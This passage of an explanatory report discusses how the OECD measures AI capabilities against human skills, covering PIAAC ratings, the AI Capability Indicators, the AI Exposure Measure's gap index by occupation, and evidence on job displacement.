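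Newer models are far stronger. By November 2026, they had reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to formally verified research mathematics. By comparison, PIAAC's hardest numeracy questions require several steps of reasoning about things like statistics, chance or spatial relationships. The 2016 forecast of 40% was almost certainly far too low. The 2021 forecast looks much closer, though "every question" may still be slightly too strong. The most likely exceptions are easy questions with pictures.

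The best evidence for that comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them, which is much like counting bottles in a package. The researchers arranged the questions in families of four close variants. They measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently, over repeated tries and across a family.

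The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best score on that measure, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

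These figures probably overstate how often a current model would fail on PIAAC. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The OECD did not select its questions this way. *HumanSightBench* (2026) partly answers this concern, because it set out to establish that people could solve its questions without regard to how models performed. It contains 2,876 short visual questions, including counting, and it also found consistent weaknesses in the models tested. In 2021 the OECD's experts had likewise rated AI lower on the easiest numeracy questions than on those at Level 2. They were least sure of their ratings for the easiest questions, but on this point the ratings have held up well.

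The OECD compares AI's 80% in literacy with a Level 3 adult's 67%, but the AI figure is the share of questions that experts think it can answer, while the adult figure is the share that a person would get right. If AI doesn't answer those questions correctly every time, its real score could be lower than 80%.

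## How do the OECD's later indicators compare AI with people and jobs?

PIAAC tests reading, arithmetic and everyday computer use, but most jobs also require people to see, move, remember and deal with one another. The OECD set up the AI and the Future of Skills project to extend Elliott's comparison to all these abilities. The team took about five years to settle on a method, and by then it had largely stopped asking experts to rate AI on individual test questions.

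### The search for a method

The team began with an online workshop in October 2020, where psychologists presented their lists of human abilities and computer scientists described how they test machines. The papers appeared in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). In the closing chapter, Elliott writes that the team had hoped to find one comprehensive list of abilities and a matching set of tests. The experts persuaded him that no single list would be enough, partly because human tests are designed for people who already have abilities that machines may lack, as the PIAAC bottle question had shown.

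Elliott proposed combining several kinds of test, using language as his example. A vocabulary test isolates one human ability. A Winograd schema, a puzzle about which noun a pronoun refers to, isolates something that is easy for people but was hard for machines. A reading question from the PISA school test mixes reading with reasoning and writing. The most complex example is a German vocational exam lasting several hours, in which technicians build a working module from technical drawings and discuss the job aloud. A machine might fail that exam because it lacks one of the abilities or because it can't combine them, and an assessor needs both the narrow tests and the whole task to tell which.

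The team then tried out three kinds of evidence in 2021 and 2022: expert ratings on school and adult tests, expert ratings on occupational tasks, and benchmarks. Mila Staneva describes how the team approached each one in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023).

After the trouble with numeracy, the team launched an online survey in June 2022 to see whether larger panels would help. It asked a wider group of computer scientists to rate AI on PISA science questions. In *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, the volume's last chapter, Elliott reports that the larger group gave no better results than small ones. The panels could not have grown much anyway, since rating one test takes several hours and he estimates that several hundred people worldwide are qualified to do it. But the survey's combined ratings closely matched the performance of GPT-3.5, a language model released that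 autumn, on the same questions. Elliott concludes that the combined ratings can be valid even where individual experts disagree. This result is encouraging, but it covers one model on one science test and does little to support the numeracy ratings.

The trial with occupational tasks went less well. Twelve experts rated AI on 13 tasks from exams that certify workers, such as moving a paralysed patient, designing a container lid and giving a manicure. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, they found AI capable of basic reasoning and language processing but weak on nuanced or physically intricate work. They were unsure how far they could change a task to suit a machine, and they sometimes knew too little about the job to see what made it difficult. They found it more natural when the team asked them to rate each ability separately, but there was confusion between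 the level AI had reached and the level the task required. Elliott decided that such tasks were better for studying how employers might use AI than for measuring what it can do.

That left benchmarks, which the original plan had treated only as background knowledge for the experts. The team commissioned two AI researchers, Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo, to write criteria for choosing good benchmarks, and the two tried them on 36 benchmarks. Benchmarks record what AI actually does, but they are scattered, researchers drop them once AI passes them, and few include results from a proper sample of people.

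Elliott concluded that the project needed both experts and benchmarks, at different stages of AI's progress on a task. While a task is far beyond AI, nobody builds a benchmark for it, but experts should find it easy to agree that AI can't do it. Once researchers start working on the task, experts disagree and benchmarks become the better evidence. After AI has mastered the task, the benchmarks fall out of use and experts can confidently say that AI can do it. Even in the middle stage, someone has to choose among the benchmarks and judge what they show as a whole.

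### Nine abilities, five levels

The OECD published the AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a beta open to comment. Elliott led the team, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them. Six of the nine scales cover mental and social abilities: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

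Each scale has five levels, ordered by how difficult they are for AI. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as retrieval by Google Search, and Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but tests are scarce near the top, so the ratings there depend on experts.

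The team places AI at the highest level where its performance is "robust and reliable" in every aspect of that level, so great strength in one aspect cannot make up for weakness in another. This is why the ratings look low for systems that can write fluent essays. All nine ratings fall between Level 2 and Level 3. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a summary from a digital policy project, puts language at Level 3 and both manipulation and robotic intelligence at Level 2. The OECD describes language models as advanced in some respects, such as the breadth of their factual knowledge, and limited in others, such as formal reasoning.

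Tests by Kelly and colleagues on simple questions support this strictness. The best models of 2026 got almost everything right on a single try, but noticeably less when they had to be right on every try. An employer who wants to leave a machine unsupervised cares about whether it is right every time.

The ratings date from November 2024. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, along with a panel of experts to answer monthly questions about AI and a workshop on the levels that most need new tests. In June 2026 the OECD's page for the project featured a new measure of occupations but listed no revised ratings and did not mention the panel or the workshop. The work may have continued unpublished, but the timetable for the ratings appears to have slipped.

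### Why not rate tasks directly?

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on jobs by asking which tasks it can do. The best-known estimate, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, is that 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation. They asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then chose nine O*NET ratings to represent perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence, which were still difficult for computers. Using a statistical model that linked these ratings to the 70 labels, they predicted the risk for the rest of the roughly 700 occupations.

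Two later studies with OECD support arrived at much lower figures, 9% and 14%. They used PIAAC data on what individual workers do, because people in the same occupation can have quite different tasks. But both started from the same 70 labels as Frey and Osborne, so the fall from 47% to 9% came largely from a different way of turning labels for occupations into estimates for jobs, not from a lower opinion of what machines could do. These estimates therefore depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with AI.

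Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva and Abel Baret of the OECD team criticise the labels in the opening chapter of Volume 1. The researchers worked from one-line descriptions that gave little indication of how hard each task was. Nobody knows whether they allowed for abilities like vision and common sense, which job descriptions leave out because everyone has them. Rating a whole job also requires expertise in both AI and job design, and the three think no expert has both.

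In 2025 the OECD added a more general argument for rating capabilities rather than tasks. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many for anyone to follow, and a single task usually requires several skills that AI affects differently. A short list of human abilities is easier to understand and stays the same as AI improves, so the scale does not have to change every time a model passes a benchmark.

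This is a good case for describing AI by its capabilities, but a less convincing one for using those capabilities to predict what happens to jobs. Employers need whole tasks done, and Volume 1 warned that a machine can have every ability a task requires and still fail to combine them. The indicators make this problem harder to see because they rate the state of the art across the whole field, so the Level 3 rating for language and the Level 2 rating for manipulation may come from different systems. Elliott's 2014 review had the same weakness.

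### The gap between AI and an occupation

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to build its AI Exposure Measure. For each of roughly 900 occupations, the measure compares the level of each ability the work requires with the level AI has reached. For example, if a job needs Level 4 in language and Level 2 in manipulation, and AI is at Level 3 in language and Level 2 in manipulation, AI falls one level short in language and meets the requirement in manipulation. The resulting AI Capability Gap Index combines the comparisons on all nine scales into a total, and a low total means the occupation is highly exposed.

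Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives these results for the groups at either end:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers score at or near zero, so on these scales AI already meets almost all the requirements of their jobs. The occupations whose requirements AI is furthest from meeting include chief executives, psychiatrists, judges and firefighters. This group is similar to Elliott's 2014 list of jobs beyond the reach of computers.

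Production and food preparation have high exposure even though robots are only at Level 2. A low rating creates a gap only if the job requires a higher level. A worker who repeats the same operation on a production line may need no more than Level 2 in manipulation, and little creativity, specialised knowledge or negotiation. Because the total covers nine scales, a job that requires little on most of them will have a small gap even if robots are poor at manipulation.

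Another possible explanation is that the index underrates the physical demands of kitchen work. In 2023 Elliott planned to link the indicators to databases such as O*NET, which describe what jobs demand of people. Picking up a wet lettuce or a limp piece of dough is easy for people, so a scale built around human workers gives it a low rating, although it may be very hard for a robot. If the job requirements came from ratings of that kind, the index makes kitchen work look closer to automation than it is. This would be the same fault that the OECD team found in Frey and Osborne's labels, which may have left out abilities that everyone shares. The result for billing clerks is therefore much more trustworthy than the one for cooks.

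### How much can the index tell us?

The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The levels differ in kind, so there is no reason to think that moving from Level 2 to Level 3 in vision is the same distance as in creativity. Adding these steps gives only a rough number, so the difference between food preparation at 2.5 and sales at 2.6 probably means nothing. The difference between clerks at 0.8 and social workers at 6.4 is too large to be an accident of the scales.

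A more serious limitation for Elliott's purposes is that the indicators don't show what share of adults have the abilities they cover. PIAAC shows what share of adults can read at Level 4, for example, but it covers far fewer abilities. The indicators can show that AI is close to doing a billing clerk's job and far from doing a social worker's, but not how many billing clerks could become social workers. In 2021 Elliott still intended to find out how many people have the abilities that AI lacks.

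In his 2023 chapter, Elliott divided the abilities people use at work into three groups. Schools teach basic abilities, such as reading, to nearly everyone. Professional abilities, such as medical or plumbing knowledge, come from specialised training. People pick up common abilities, such as speech, movement and everyday reasoning, without much teaching. People would need more schooling if AI advanced fastest in the common abilities, but might need less if it advanced fastest in the other two groups. Elliott expected large numbers of people to lose their work only if AI advanced quickly in all three. The OECD's nine published scales do not follow this division, and some, such as language, span more than one group.

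The OECD can only partly address the lack of tests at the upper levels. Social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so experts fill the gaps. Elliott would reply that experts easily agree about abilities far beyond AI. That holds only while AI remains far from having those abilities, and the OECD did not expect to start developing new tests until 2027.

AI has progressed so fast since November 2024 that the OECD's ratings of it are now doubtful. The scales are still usable, since only AI's position on them needs to change, but the occupational results depend on that position. According to Wealth Professional, if AI rose by one level in the cognitive abilities, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. Given what models have since done in programming contests and research mathematics,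 this scenario may already describe 2026 better than the main results do, at least for problem solving.

Other researchers have built exposure measures from evidence other than capability ratings. Each measures something real, but the evidence differs so much that there is little reason to expect the results to agree. Volume 1 describes one measure that matches the wording of AI patents to job descriptions, and another that asks gig workers how closely AI applications relate to the abilities used at work. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, sorted millions of users' conversations by the work tasks they involved. The OECD objects that this covers only what people do in a chat window.

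None of the OECD's later indicators shows whether automation would be profitable. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports the OECD's warning that its index is not a prediction of job losses. The warning is easy to miss. Wealth Professional began its article by telling readers that clerical workers face displacement "now". Later, the article quotes Jeffrey Roach, an economist at the American firm LPL Financial, on diagnostic imaging centres. Many people had expected the centres to cut staff as AI took over the analysis, but cheaper scans brought in more patients and the centres were hiring. Demand for bookkeeping, by contrast, had fallen.

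Workplace surveys support the OECD's caution. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, found no sign of widespread displacement. Few firms said AI had played a major part in cutting staff. The risk appeared larger for workers who were low-skilled, early in their careers or at large employers. An index of occupations can't capture most of these differences, because it gives a new bookkeeper the same score as one with thirty years' experience.

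*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of American workers about how they use generative AI, which produces text and images. Exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use between occupations and tasks. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI at all. People who did nearly identical work and had the same tools available differed in whether they chose to use them.
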